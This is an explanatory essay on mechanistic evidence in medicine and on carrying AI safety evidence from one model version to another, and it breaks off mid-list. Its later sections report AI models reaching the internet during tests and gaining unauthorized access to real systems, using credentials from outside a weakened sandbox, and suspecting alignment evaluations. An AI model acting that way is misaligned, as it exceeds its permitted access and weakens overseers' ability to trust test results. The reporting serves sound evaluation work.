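A mechanism is an arrangement of parts that together produce a result, as the heart's chambers and valves pump blood. It exists whether or not anyone knows about it. Evidence for it can come from laboratory experiments, scans, autopsies, animal studies or trials. Even if the mechanism is real, it can be wrong to infer from it that a treatment will help.

Howick (2011), in *Exposing the Vanities—and a Qualified Defense—of Mechanistic Reasoning*, defines mechanistic reasoning as a chain or web of inferences from a treatment, through all the relevant mechanisms, to an outcome that matters to patients. He counts only this inference as evidence about the treatment, so a correct description of how estrogen attaches to cells is not yet evidence about its effect on heart attacks. Similarly, experiments on memory can show that spaced practice works, but several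 more inferences are needed to conclude that a particular tutor improves exam results.

### Howick's qualified defense

Howick was responding both to philosophers who considered evidence of mechanisms indispensable and to supporters of evidence-based medicine (EBM), the movement behind GRADE, who gave it little or no weight. His argument has five steps:

1. Knowledge of mechanisms supports a prediction only if it covers the relevant mechanisms between treatment and outcome, and what the treatment does to each.
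2. Such knowledge is hard to get. Researchers overlook mechanisms, and even a familiar one can respond to a treatment in unexpected ways.
3. No evidence is perfect, including trials, so the fair test of a piece of mechanistic reasoning is whether it avoids these known faults.
4. It avoids them if researchers have identified the linking mechanisms and established how they respond to the treatment, and if the inference allows for complexity and chance.
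5. Reasoning that meets both conditions is therefore evidence that a treatment works, and is occasionally enough without a trial.

His example is the treatment of large goiters, swellings of the thyroid gland that can obstruct the airway. Studies had shown that radiotherapy shrinks goiters and is generally safe, and a smaller obstruction should make breathing easier. Researchers ran a trial anyway, and the patients did breathe better. But few treatments rest on such a short and simple chain of reasoning, and studies of patients had already confirmed that the goiters shrink.

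Hormone replacement therapy also seemed to have a good mechanism. Researchers believed that estrogen lowered blood fats, widened blood vessels and made clots less likely, so they expected it to prevent heart attacks and strokes. Studies that compared women who took hormones with women who didn't seemed to confirm this. In 2002, however, a randomized trial with 16,608 women found more heart disease, strokes and breast cancer among those taking estrogen with a second hormone, progestin. They also had about twice as many blood clots in the lungs, although estrogen was expected to make clots less likely. Some researchers still think the treatment protects women in their fifties, and point out that most of the trial's participants were older.

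Howick points out that in the earlier studies, women who didn't take hormones were also more likely to be murdered. Hormones could hardly explain that, so the two groups must have differed in other ways.

Howick's list of failures also includes the advice to put babies to sleep on their stomachs. Doctors gave this advice for decades, partly because they feared a baby lying on its back might choke on vomit. But sleeping on the stomach increases the risk of sudden infant death. Ruth Gilbert and colleagues estimated in 2005 that a systematic review in 1970 might have prevented more than 10,000 deaths in the United Kingdom alone.

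A plausible mechanism can do harm by making people feel they needn't check whether a product works. Wilde (2023), in *The EBM+ movement*, describes this as the problem of story-telling, where a gripping account of how a treatment works discourages further research. Lindle's advertisement has the same effect if readers take "clinically proven methods" as a reason not to ask for results.

### The Russo–Williamson thesis

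In 2007, the philosophers Federica Russo and Jon Williamson proposed that a causal claim in medicine normally needs support of two kinds. As Williamson (2019), in *Establishing Causal Claims in Medicine*, explains the thesis, researchers have to establish both of these:

- **Correlation:** the supposed cause and effect go together, even after researchers allow for other factors related to both.
- **Mechanism:** some mechanism leads from the cause to the effect and can account for the correlation.

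Researchers need to establish that a mechanism exists, but they don't need to know its details. The word "normally" allows for unusual cases, such as harm caused by a failure to treat, where no physical process connects the cause to the effect.

The thesis is based on the many ways a correlation can mislead. Williamson lists twelve explanations for a correlation between A and B besides A causing B, including chance, bias, reverse causation and trends that happen to coincide. Evidence about mechanisms helps researchers choose between these explanations. For example, the largest study of mobile phones and cancer found more of certain cancers among the heaviest callers, and another large study had similar results. But the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC) found only weak evidence of a mechanism and judged chance or bias the most likely explanation, although it didn't rule out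 a causal link.

Howick objects that doctors have accepted many treatments without knowing how they work. They used aspirin for a century before anyone identified how it relieves pain, and general anesthesia is still poorly understood. Patients can also die while doctors wait to learn how a treatment works. In the 1840s, Ignaz Semmelweis showed that hand disinfection reduced deaths from childbed fever, but other doctors rejected his findings, arguably because they had no germ theory to explain them.

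Williamson replies that trials alone can show that a mechanism exists. If enough large, careful trials agree, and researchers can rule out bias and chance, something must connect the treatment to the outcome, even if nobody knows what. This answers the aspirin example, but it also makes the thesis less demanding than it looks, because very good trials can satisfy both requirements. Williamson thinks research rarely reaches that standard.

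The two philosophers also give different reasons for discounting a trial of retroactive prayer. In 2000, a researcher randomly divided the records of 3,393 patients who had been in the hospital between 1990 and 1996 into two groups, and someone then prayed for one group. That group had had shorter fevers and hospital stays. Williamson argues that the result can't establish a causal effect because science has no place for a mechanism that works backward in time. Howick rejects it because of weaknesses in the study, such as the tiny differences between the groups and the possibility that the researcher picked the outcomes after seeing the data.

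### Grading mechanisms with EBM+

Williamson and others have turned the thesis into a review procedure called EBM+. Wilde, who helped to write its manual, describes these steps:

1. Reviewers rate the quality of the clinical studies on the same four levels as GRADE.
2. They use those studies to grade two claims: that the treatment and the outcome are correlated, and that some mechanism can account for the correlation.
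3. They assess laboratory work and other studies of the mechanism, and revise both grades.
4. They give the causal claim the lower of the two grades.
5. If they want to apply the result to other people, they also grade the claim that similar mechanisms operate in those people.

The seven possible grades are established, provisionally established, arguably true, speculative, arguably false, provisionally ruled out and ruled out. Suppose reviewers grade the mechanism of an AI tutor as provisionally established because of decades of research on memory. If the only study of the tutor itself is a small pilot without a control group, they might grade the correlation as speculative. The lower grade counts, so the claim that the tutor improves learning is also speculative, and the company can't make up for the missing trial by citing more theory.

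Critics worry that EBM+ doesn't do enough about financial conflicts of interest. A company could, for instance, sponsor laboratory studies that make its product's mechanism look convincing. According to Wilde, Williamson replies that two independent kinds of evidence leave less room for biased judgment than one. Reviewers would have to use EBM+ much more widely to find out whether he is right.

### Where the two sides disagree

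Both sides accept that excellent trials can be enough to establish that a treatment works, and neither would accept a treatment just because there is a plausible story about how it works. They disagree about how evidence of mechanisms ranks against trials. Howick thinks the quality of mechanistic reasoning has to be shown in each case, and that a good trial can overrule it. Williamson wants reviewers always to consider evidence of mechanisms alongside trials, and he thinks it can sometimes outweigh a trial or make one unnecessary.

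The difference matters most when people could die in a trial. Some newborns have lungs too immature to supply enough oxygen, and a machine called ECMO can oxygenate their blood outside the body. Early nonrandomized studies suggested that it raised survival from about 20% to about 80%. Researchers still ran at least five randomized trials, and babies in the control groups died. Williamson considers these trials unnecessary, because the effect was so large and doctors understood exactly how the machine worked. Some supporters of EBM agree that very large effects don't need randomized trials, so the two sides disagree less than their debate suggests.

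The disagreement makes little practical difference for most AI products, because they have neither excellent trials nor a fully understood mechanism. Neither side would consider their benefits established.

### Taking a result to new people and places

Mechanisms might also help researchers extrapolate a study's result to people or circumstances it didn't cover. *Problems with using mechanisms to solve the problem of extrapolation* (Howick, Glasziou and Aronson, 2013) describes four obstacles.

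Knowledge of mechanisms is often incomplete. A nutrition program in Tamil Nadu, India, combined extra food for young children and mothers with education and health care, and severe malnutrition fell by at least a third among children aged 6 to 24 months. A similar program in Bangladesh had little or no effect. Food nourishes people the same way in both places, but in Bangladesh much of the extra food went to other family members. Men did the shopping, and in many homes the mother-in-law made decisions about food, which planners could have missed even if they knew all about nutrition.

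Laboratory findings may not hold in ordinary conditions. In the laboratory, the herbal remedy St. John's wort activates enzymes that help break down about half of known drugs, as well as many steroids. Yet a clinical study found that it didn't lower people's levels of certain steroid hormones, presumably because their bodies compensated.

The same mechanism can have opposite effects in different people. Epilepsy drugs sometimes cause seizures, and antidepressants can make depression worse.

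The remaining obstacle is what the philosopher Daniel Steel calls the extrapolator's circle. To predict an effect in humans from a study of rats, researchers first need to know that the relevant mechanisms are similar in both. But if they already know enough about the human mechanisms to be sure of that, they may not need the rat study.

Steel's solution is to compare only the steps most likely to differ, especially late ones that every route to the outcome must pass through. He calls this comparative process tracing. His example is aflatoxin, a mold poison that causes liver cancer in rats but has much less effect in mice. The first stage of its breakdown is similar in rats, mice and humans. In the second stage, mice neutralize the harmful product very effectively, while rats and humans do not. Rats are therefore the better guide to the danger for humans.

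Howick and colleagues object that the rat study was redundant because each of these comparisons needed human data. Tonelli and Williamson (2020) reply convincingly in *Mechanisms in clinical practice* that human samples can show that the steps toward cancer exist in people, but not whether those steps increase cancer overall, since other processes might cancel them out. The animal study provides evidence of the overall effect.

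Williamson argues that mechanisms explain extrapolation better than the main rival account, which combines strong trials in one group with weaker studies that point the same way in another. The rival account sets a lower standard of evidence for the people who will use the treatment. It also can't explain some of IARC's decisions. IARC classified benzo[a]pyrene, a chemical in smoke, as a cause of human cancer without any human studies that had measured exposure to it separately. IARC had excellent animal studies and strong evidence that the chemical acts in much the same way in people. But it refused to extrapolate from rats to people for d-limonene, a substance in citrus oil, because the kidney damage d-limonene causes depends on a protein that only male rats have.

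Mechanisms can also justify extending a treatment to more patients. Ivacaftor, a drug for cystic fibrosis, helps a faulty protein work better. Its developers designed it for people with one mutation, and trials showed that it helped those patients. In 2017, the FDA extended its use to people with other mutations that leave the protein partly working, without requiring a randomized trial for each mutation.

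Howick and colleagues accept that knowing a mechanism helps in some cases, and their best examples are cases where it gives a reason not to extrapolate. The arthritis drug benoxaprofen worked in trials with people aged 18 to 65, but it killed some elderly patients. Doctors could have foreseen the danger, because the liver breaks down the drug and liver function declines with age. One important difference is enough to make an extrapolation unsafe, but to justify an extrapolation, we need to be confident in every step of the mechanism and confident that nothing cancels the effect. Mechanistic reasoning is therefore usually better for ruling out borrowed evidence than for supporting it.

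### Five steps in numbers

Doubts about the steps of a mechanism add up, as doubts about the transfer links do. If a product works only when all five steps succeed, its chance of success is:

P(all five) = P(step 1) × P(step 2, given step 1) × … × P(step 5, given steps 1 to 4).

If each of five steps has a 90% chance of succeeding, the whole chain has a 59% chance (0.9⁵). At 80% each, it has a 33% chance (0.8⁵). The steps don't have to be independent, because each probability assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded. To be 90% sure of the whole chain, a company would need to be about 98% sure of every step. Adding a detail to an explanation can make it more persuasive, but it also makes the explanation less likely to be true if the product can't work without that detail.

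The calculation leaves out several things:

- **Side effects by other routes:** hormone therapy increased the risk of breast cancer, which was no part of the argument about the heart.
- **Benefits by other routes:** a tutor might help simply because pupils spend more time on math, so 33% isn't the chance that it helps at all.
- **Partial success:** if half the pupils keep using the tutor and half of those use it properly, only a quarter get the intended treatment.

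Side effects can change the decision even if they are less likely than the benefit. Suppose an AI tutor has a 59% chance of raising exam scores by 0.2 standard deviations, and a 20% chance of lowering them by 0.3 because pupils stop doing other homework. The expected gain is 0.59 × 0.2 − 0.20 × 0.3, or about 0.06. Without the side effect, it would be about 0.12.

A safety claim is even harder to support in this way, because it must rule out every route to serious harm, while a product can be beneficial if just one route to a benefit works. The argument is strongest when a barrier completely blocks a route to harm. For example, an AI tutor that can't send messages can't email a pupil's answers to a stranger, but it could still give bad advice.

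### The AI tutor step by step

Research on spaced practice gives the AI tutor's maker good initial evidence. In 2006, Nicholas Cepeda and colleagues reviewed 317 experiments and found that people generally remember more if they spread their study over several sessions. But the experiments mostly tested memory for words and facts, so they are weaker evidence about solving unfamiliar math problems.

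The evidence for feedback is more mixed. Avraham Kluger and Angelo DeNisi's 1996 meta-analysis found that feedback improved performance by 0.41 standard deviations on average, but made it worse in more than a third of cases. Giving pupils feedback therefore doesn't guarantee that they will do better.

For the tutor to work as its maker describes, at least five steps must hold.

| What must happen | Cheap way to check |
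|---|---|
| Pupils return when they are due to practice | Look at usage logs |
| The tutor brings back the right topics after suitable gaps | Inspect the schedules it has given pupils |
| Pupils try to remember an answer before they see it | Look for requests for answers in the logs and watch a few lessons |
| The feedback is correct, and pupils use it | Ask teachers to rate a sample, then see whether pupils repeat the same mistakes |
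| Pupils remember more weeks later, without the tutor, than they would have otherwise | None: this needs a later exam and a comparison group |

A school or company could check most of the first four steps in a few weeks. The third step deserves particular attention because students in the Turkish trial often just asked GPT Base for the answer. Logs would not show whether pupils got their answers from another chatbot, so someone should also watch them work.

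If each step initially has an 80% chance of holding and these checks raise the first four to 98%, the chance that the whole chain holds rises from 33% to about 74%. That would be a good reason to run a trial, but it wouldn't replace one, because none of the checks measures whether pupils learn more overall. A failed check is more decisive than a passed one. If most pupils stop using the tutor after a week, they can't be getting the benefits of spaced practice from it, however good the research on memory is.

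### The FDA's plausible mechanism framework

US drug regulators now propose to give mechanisms a larger role in evaluating treatments for very rare genetic diseases. In 2025, doctors in Philadelphia treated a baby known as KJ with a gene-editing therapy designed for his mutation. Nobody could run a randomized trial of it because it was made for one child. His disease had become so severe that he was listed for a liver transplant. According to *FDA's Plausible Mechanism Pathway for Personalized Therapies* (2026), a paper from the Oligonucleotide Therapeutics Society, the FDA cleared the experimental treatment after only a week of review.

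That November, two FDA leaders proposed a way to approve such therapies in Prasad and Makary (2025), in *FDA's New Plausible Mechanism Pathway*. A non-binding draft followed in February 2026, the FDA's *Considerations for the Use of the Plausible Mechanism Framework* (2026). It focuses on gene editing and treatments based on RNA, the molecule that carries genetic instructions within cells, though other therapies may qualify. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Advances a “Plausible Mechanism” Framework for Rare Disease Drug Development* (2026), an account by a law firm, lists five elements:

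- a specific genetic, cellular or molecular abnormality with a clear link to the disease;
- a therapy that targets this abnormality or a closely related process;
- good records of how the disease develops without treatment;
- confirmation that the therapy reached or edited its target;
- an improvement in the patients' health or in the course of their disease.

The FDA's plausible mechanism framework requires evidence of both a mechanism and an effect, much as Russo and Williamson recommend. A company must show that patients improved and that neither another treatment nor the disease's natural ups and downs can reasonably explain the improvement. The FDA keeps its existing legal standard of "substantial evidence", which a company can meet with one adequate and well-controlled study plus confirmatory evidence. Records of untreated patients can take the place of a control group.

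Later versions of a therapy can rely more heavily on the mechanism. Once the FDA has approved a gene-editing product, its maker may be able to add versions for other mutations if they have what the draft calls a "highly supported" mechanism of action. In October 2026, the agency issued a second draft, *Individualized Human Genome Editing Products* (2026), on applications for such products and how to manage them after approval. *FDA unveils guidance for ‘plug and play’ gene therapies* (Jensen, 2026) describes it as a framework for therapies that help different groups of patients with the same disease.

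Because so few patients will have received a therapy before approval, the FDA expects companies to keep collecting safety data afterward. If there are signs that the therapy's effect could fade, companies must also track whether it still works. Arnold & Porter notes that the February draft gives few details about how this follow-up will work.

Some critics fear that the framework will be applied too widely. Holly Fernandez Lynch and Steven Joffe of the University of Pennsylvania support it for diseases that affect one or a few patients. But in their comment to the agency, Penn LDI's *Refining FDA's Plausible Mechanism Framework* (2026), they warn against extending it in ways that would lower the FDA's standards. In the draft, the FDA asks companies to explain why they can't run a randomized trial, yet its leaders have also talked about using the framework for common diseases. Robert Steinbrook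 of the advocacy group Public Citizen wants the agency to reserve it for diseases with well-understood causes, according to Gardner and Lim's *What the shutdown's end means for FDA* (2025).

Patient groups have the opposite concern. Pink Sheet's *US FDA’s Plausible Mechanism Framework May Exclude Patients It Aims To Help* reports that many rare diseases may lack the records of untreated patients that the draft requires. Old records can also make a new therapy look better than it is, because ordinary care improves over time. In published comments, the International Society for Pharmacoepidemiology (ISPE, 2026) asked the FDA to specify that these records should be contemporary.

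The maker of an AI tutor would have a much weaker case for such an exception. Pupils struggle with math for many reasons, and a company with thousands of users can randomly assign some of them to wait a term. Switching to a new language model is also less predictable than aiming a gene editor at a different mutation in the same gene. But the FDA's demand for follow-up after approval would suit AI tutors well, since pupils may lose interest and each update can change how the tutor teaches.

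## Safety evidence carried over from an earlier or underlying model

A developer that releases a new AI model every few months can't gather years of experience with each one, so it usually borrows safety evidence from the previous model, on the grounds that little has changed. A company that builds an app on another company's model borrows evidence from tests of that model. Borrowing evidence is riskier for safety claims than for benefit claims, because serious harms can be rare and a small change can create new ones.

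### The rule of three

Suppose a product seriously harms a fraction p of its users. If the cases are independent, the chance that n users all avoid serious harm is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that remains plausible after n users without a serious harm is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Users without a serious harm | Highest rate still plausible |
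|---|---|
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |

Even if none of the 200 people in the pilot study of Lindle, the invented anxiety chatbot, was seriously harmed, the true rate of serious harm could still be 1.5%, or 15,000 in every million users. If one user were seriously harmed, the company would need about 47,000 users, instead of 30,000, to show a rate below 1 in 10,000. These figures assume that the company learns of every serious harm, so it can't count people who deleted the app and never answered a follow-up message as unharmed.

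Much of a large safety record may come from earlier versions of a product. Suppose 27,000 people used Lindle's old language model and 3,000 have used the new one, all without serious harm. If the two models are equally safe, the company can combine the records and show a rate of serious harm below 1 in 10,000. Without that assumption, it can use only the new model's record, which shows a rate below 1 in 1,000.

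Testers need fewer cases if they know where the danger lies. If Lindle could do serious harm only during a suicidal crisis, and 1% of users have one, then 300 realistic crisis conversations without a failure would be as informative as 30,000 ordinary users. But this works only for dangers the testers have thought of. Suppose an update lets Lindle remember earlier conversations, and Lindle brings up a user's old suicide plan on a night when the user only wants help falling asleep. Neither tests with crisis messages nor the record of a version without memory would reveal this problem. Lindle's breathing exercises would probably still help after the update, because they haven't changed.

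### The EU's safe reference models

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess "systemic risks", which are large-scale dangers such as help with biological weapons. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code published in July 2025. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) lets a developer skip some of the usual checks if a new model is about as safe as an accepted one. According to the European Commission, the code's safety chapter is relevant only to the small number of companies with the most advanced models. It wouldn't normally apply to a company that only builds an app like Lindle on such a model.

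The developer makes the comparison separately for each risk. The code lists four that every developer must consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. A new model might therefore qualify for lighter checks on manipulation but not on cyberattacks.

An earlier model can serve as a safe reference model if it meets three conditions:

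- It was on the market before the safety chapter came out, or it has been through the full risk assessment. In the second case, the developer must have judged its risks acceptable and sent a report to the AI Office, the Commission body that oversees the rules.
- The developer knows enough about its design, abilities, tendencies and safeguards. The code takes this for granted with a developer's own models. For another company's model, the developer is assumed to know enough if it has everything a full assessment would require, including the model's parameters, the numbers it learned in training.
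- There are no other reasonable grounds to think that its risks are unacceptable.

Under the exception for older models, a reference model may never have had the full assessment. This matters more for smaller, cheaper models, which could still qualify, than for new frontier models, which would usually score too high to match a model from early 2025.

The new model counts as "similarly safe or safer" if it also meets three conditions:

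- After examining the possible risks, the developer doesn't reasonably foresee any materially different way for the harm to come about.
- On all the relevant "light-weight benchmarks", the new model scores no higher than the reference model, within a negligible margin of error. The developer may disregard minor gains in capability that don't materially increase the risk.
- The developer knows of no difference in design, abilities, tendencies, tools or safeguards that could foreseeably make the risk materially higher, and has no other reasonable grounds to think it is.

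Several duties then fall away:

| Usual duty | For a similarly safe or safer model |
|---|---|
| Independent outside experts evaluate the model | Not required for that risk |
| Outside evaluators get free access after release, including to the version with the fewest safeguards | Not required for that risk |
| The developer updates its report on its most capable models every six months | Not required if the model qualifies for every identified risk |
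| The developer publishes a summary of the report, where this helps to assess or reduce risks | Not required |

The developer must still run its own evaluations, decide whether the risks are acceptable and report serious incidents. It must also explain to the AI Office how both models meet the conditions. The exemption therefore mainly removes checks by outsiders, who would be well placed to notice a mistaken comparison.

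If the reference model loses its status, the developer has six months to find another one or complete the work it skipped. The code doesn't automatically require the developer to withdraw the newer model in the meantime, but the developer must act if it no longer considers the risks acceptable. Six months is a long time in this industry. Anthropic, for example, released Mythos 5.1 and Mythos 5.2 ten weeks apart.

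### Whether light-weight benchmarks are enough

Equal scores on a lightweight benchmark alone don't show that the old and new models are equivalent, because the benchmark may be too small to detect an important difference. Suppose both models answer half of 200 questions correctly. If their errors are independent, the 95% confidence interval for the difference is about 10 percentage points either way. With 2,000 questions, it narrows to about 3 points either way.

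Samwald and colleagues address part of this problem by requiring a "sufficiently wide safety margin" for measurement errors and missing information about the reference model. A developer could apply this by requiring the whole confidence interval for the increase in score to stay below a limit set in advance, such as 2 points. A new model with the same score as the reference on 2,000 questions would then fail, because the true increase could be 3 points. But the code gives no number and doesn't prescribe this method, so each developer can propose its own margin.

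The benchmarks must also meet the code's general standards for evaluations, which require testers to try hard to bring out a model's full abilities and to reduce the risk that it deliberately underperforms. The comparison is therefore stricter than "light-weight" suggests.

A more serious weakness is that low scores on tests of ability don't show how a model will use the abilities it has. Two models may know the same amount about poisons, while only one refuses to explain how to use them. The code covers such tendencies, but mainly "known" differences in them, and a developer that hasn't looked closely may not know of any.

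A model's risk can also look different depending on which model it is compared with. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, a report on the model's tests and risks, describes a model that doesn't advance the company's overall capabilities beyond those of its most powerful models. But Anthropic rated its alignment risk, the risk of catastrophic harm from a model that acts against its developers' intentions, as higher than for earlier Sonnet models, though still very low.

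Small increases in risk could add up if each similarly safe model became the reference for the next, as they did with medical devices and their predicates. The code doesn't expressly rule this out. But a reference model released after the code must have undergone the full assessment, while the developer of a similarly safe model may have skipped parts of it. The most natural reading is that such a model can't be a reference until its developer completes those parts.

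There is little public guidance on applying the rule. METR's (2025) template for a safety framework includes a section on similarly safe or safer models, but it is not an official interpretation. Outsiders may also find it hard to learn how often developers use the rule, since developers don't have to publish a summary for a model that qualifies.

### How fine-tuning changes a model's safety

Many companies fine-tune an existing model, which means training it further for a particular task. A company that makes a medical chatbot this way might cite the original model's safety tests. Those tests may or may not still apply, depending on the fine-tuning.

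Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) put 1,100 dangerous medical questions to 15 models in *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails*. The questions covered subjects such as covert poisoning and lethal overdoses, and many looked like ordinary professional inquiries. Another AI model judged the answers, and human experts checked a sample. Three of the medical models were versions of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that Meta lets anyone download and modify.

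| Model | Unsafe answers | Answers with concrete instructions for harm |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the original | 1.6% | 1.5% |
| A version called simply "Medical-Finetuned" | 4.8% | 4.0% |
| Aloe Beta | 23.9% | 19.4% |
| UltraMedical | 61.2% | 47.5% |

A buyer who relied on the original model's score would have underestimated the rate of unsafe answers by a factor of 3 for one product and 38 for another. Li and colleagues infer that the outcome depends on both what the fine-tuning trains a model to do and whether the data are medical. They didn't vary the training, so they can't tell which part of UltraMedical's training was responsible.

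Adding a safety filter can make a model safer but less helpful. When the researchers put a filter called Llama Guard in front of the original model, unsafe answers fell from 1.6% to 0.1%. But the score for giving safe and useful guidance fell from 96.2 to 1.3 out of 100, because the filter mostly blocked the questions. A company that adds such a filter may need new evidence that its product still helps people.

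*Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) reports a similar spread among public versions of a still smaller model, Llama 3.2 1B. Compared with Meta's instruction-trained model, one fine-tuned version lost 14 points on a set of safety tests and another gained 6. A version adapted for calling software functions lost 5.7 points, more than the 1.9 lost by a version whose makers had tried to remove its refusals. The purpose of the fine-tuning did not reliably predict its effect on safety. Fine-tuned versions of one of Alibaba's Qwen models showed no loss of safety on average.

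Some products that carry a model's name may never have had that model's safety training. Meta publishes Llama 3.2 1B both with and without instruction training, and the version without it scored 17 points lower on safety. A buyer should therefore ask which version a company started from.

### Why UltraMedical did well in another study

In April 2026, a different test gave almost the opposite result for UltraMedical. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (Nakao and Takemoto, 2026) tested 72 models as controllers of a simulated hospital robot. It gave each model 270 harmful commands, such as to ignore an emergency alarm or give a patient someone else's medication, and counted how often the model's response violated medical ethics.

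The study compared each of 14 medical models with a general-purpose counterpart. Seven were safer, and the medical models' violation rate was 3.4 points lower on average, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The UltraMedical models were consistently safer, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and the Aloe models were less safe. A small version of Google's medical model, MedGemma, was less safe than its counterpart, while a large version was safer.

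Neither study tested why UltraMedical's results differ so much, but the different starting points probably explain part of it. The original Llama gave unsafe answers to only 1.6% of the medical questions, so fine-tuning could hardly improve its score but could easily worsen it. With the robot, every Llama model had a violation rate above 60%, so a large improvement was possible.

The two tasks also require different skills. Practice answering medical questions may make a model more willing to give details, which is dangerous if the question is how to poison someone. To control the robot, a model has to choose one of 11 actions and write it in a fixed format. A model that got worse at this could seem safer just because it failed to carry out harmful commands. Nakao and Takemoto checked whether models refused harmless commands too often, but a muddled reply wouldn't necessarily count as a refusal.

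The studies do agree that Aloe was less safe than the original model. A company that cited the robot study's UltraMedical result as evidence for a medical chatbot would be borrowing evidence about a different outcome in a different setting, even if the chatbot used exactly the same model.

### Different results from the same training

Repeating the same fine-tuning can also produce a model with a different level of safety. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two small models on two sets of ordinary questions and answers with no safety-related material. They repeated each training run five times, changing only the random seed, a number that determines chance details such as the order of the examples. They saved the model at five stages of each run and, including additional experiments, produced 150 versions.

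The researchers then gave each version 440 unsafe requests. Fine-tuning on these collections always made the models comply more often. In the most extreme case, two versions trained with the same data and settings complied with 73% and 82% of the requests. Chance in both the training and the models' answers contributed to the difference. A company that trained five versions and reported only the safest could make its method look better than it was.

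Fraser and colleagues also trained one of the models on its own answers to the same questions. It ended up much less harmful than when trained on human-written answers, which suggests that new content does more damage than fine-tuning itself. But a developer can't rely on this finding to predict a particular product's safety. It should test the exact version it plans to release, since even repeating the same training can produce a different result.

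### How Anthropic reuses earlier assessments

The largest developers also compare each new model with earlier ones. Anthropic's most capable models come in two forms. Mythos is for approved organizations, and Fable adds stronger safeguards so that anyone can use it. Anthropic's other main lines are Opus and Sonnet.

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 24, 2026) relied on an assessment of Fable 5, which had rated that model's alignment risk as very low. Anthropic argued that Opus 5 was not more capable overall than Fable 5 and showed no new worrying alignment properties. This argument closely resembles the EU's comparison with a reference model, although Anthropic made it under its own scaling policy.

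Six days later, Anthropic disclosed incidents that cast doubt on its earlier ratings. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* reported that Claude models had reached the internet during tests and gained unauthorized access to the real systems of three organizations. Anthropic found the incidents only when it reviewed past test transcripts, after OpenAI had disclosed a similar case. On September 1, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised the company's rating of alignment risk from very low to low because the incidents had made the company less certain. Opus 5 may well have been as safe as Fable 5, but a rating borrowed from an earlier model carries over any mistakes in the original rating.

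In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic argues that its models are very unlikely to have severe, widespread misalignment that it doesn't know about. It bases this on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately harmful training methods, an examination of how it trained the current models, and tests of those models. It also acknowledges that abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow, which would weaken the evidence from earlier models.

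Outside evaluators borrow evidence too. METR (2026) assessed how well Mythos 5.1 could do AI research, but ran only a few tests of its own. It relied mainly on trends among previous models and on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks. For Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) tested an early snapshot and recorded its conclusions on September 23, almost seven weeks before the release. If Anthropic changed the model in a relevant way after that snapshot, these tests are also borrowed evidence for the released version.

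### When successive models behave differently

An upgrade can reduce some risks and increase others. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that it did better than Opus 5 in long conversations about biological weapons, but worse in those about surveillance and influence operations. When tested as an agent without the product's extra safeguards, it refused malicious requests less often than any other model compared. A general statement that Opus 5.5 was "comparable" to its predecessor would hide these changes.

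The difference can also be very large. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, November 2026) reported tests in a sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain a model. Anthropic had weakened the sandbox to see whether the models would use credentials or files from outside it.

| Model | Scenarios in which it used outside credentials or files |
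|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

Using Mythos 5's result to predict Mythos 5.2's would have overestimated this behavior by a factor of about 13. The result from Opus 5.5, which belongs to another product line, would have been a much better predictor. This change was an improvement, but a developer that assumed models with similar names behave similarly could just as easily miss a change for the worse.

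Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 are a closer match. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) confirms that they are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Tests of the model's own tendencies should therefore carry over well from one to the other, but tests of what a malicious user can get from it should not, because those results depend on the safeguards.

Pogorelec explains that when Fable's safeguards block a request, an older model answers instead, with Opus 4.8 handling cybersecurity and Opus 5 handling biology. The safety of those answers depends on the older models. In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1, and Anthropic says its safeguards are just as robust. The drop would be an improvement if it came only from fewer false alarms. To check, an evaluator would need to know how many dangerous requests got past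 each version.

In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a critical reading of the system card, Mowshowitz (2026) is skeptical of judging each model mainly by how it differs from the last. He thinks Anthropic usually makes good decisions and that this small step probably didn't cross a dangerous line, but he doubts the method would give advance warning of a model that does. He wants Anthropic to specify which biology results would trigger stricter safeguards. A limit fixed in advance would stay the same however many small steps a developer took toward it.

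### Models that suspect a test

Direct tests of a new model can also mislead, because a model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than it would in ordinary use. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Mythos 5.2 also voiced such suspicions more often than other recent Claude models, according to Pogorelec. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes the model's behavior in real use harder to predict.

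A model can suspect a test without changing its behavior, so the 96% doesn't mean that almost all the results were misleading. But the suspicion makes comparisons between versions less certain. If Mythos 5.2 recognized the weakened sandbox as a test more often than Mythos 5 did, that could explain some of the fall from 39% to 3.1%. Using the older model as a reference wouldn't correct for this unless both models suspected the test equally often.

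Researchers could make the scenarios more realistic and see whether the rate rises. They could also compare test results with records of real use, where there are fewer signs of an evaluation. Rare harms take time to appear in real use, however, and the developer may have replaced the model by the time 30,000 people have used it.

### Approving updates in advance

US regulators have a way to deal with frequent updates to medical devices. In December 2022, Congress gave the FDA explicit authority to approve predetermined change control plans, which set out the updates a company may make without a new review. The FDA published final guidance on such plans for AI devices two years later. A plan has three parts:

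- a description of the specific changes the company expects to make;
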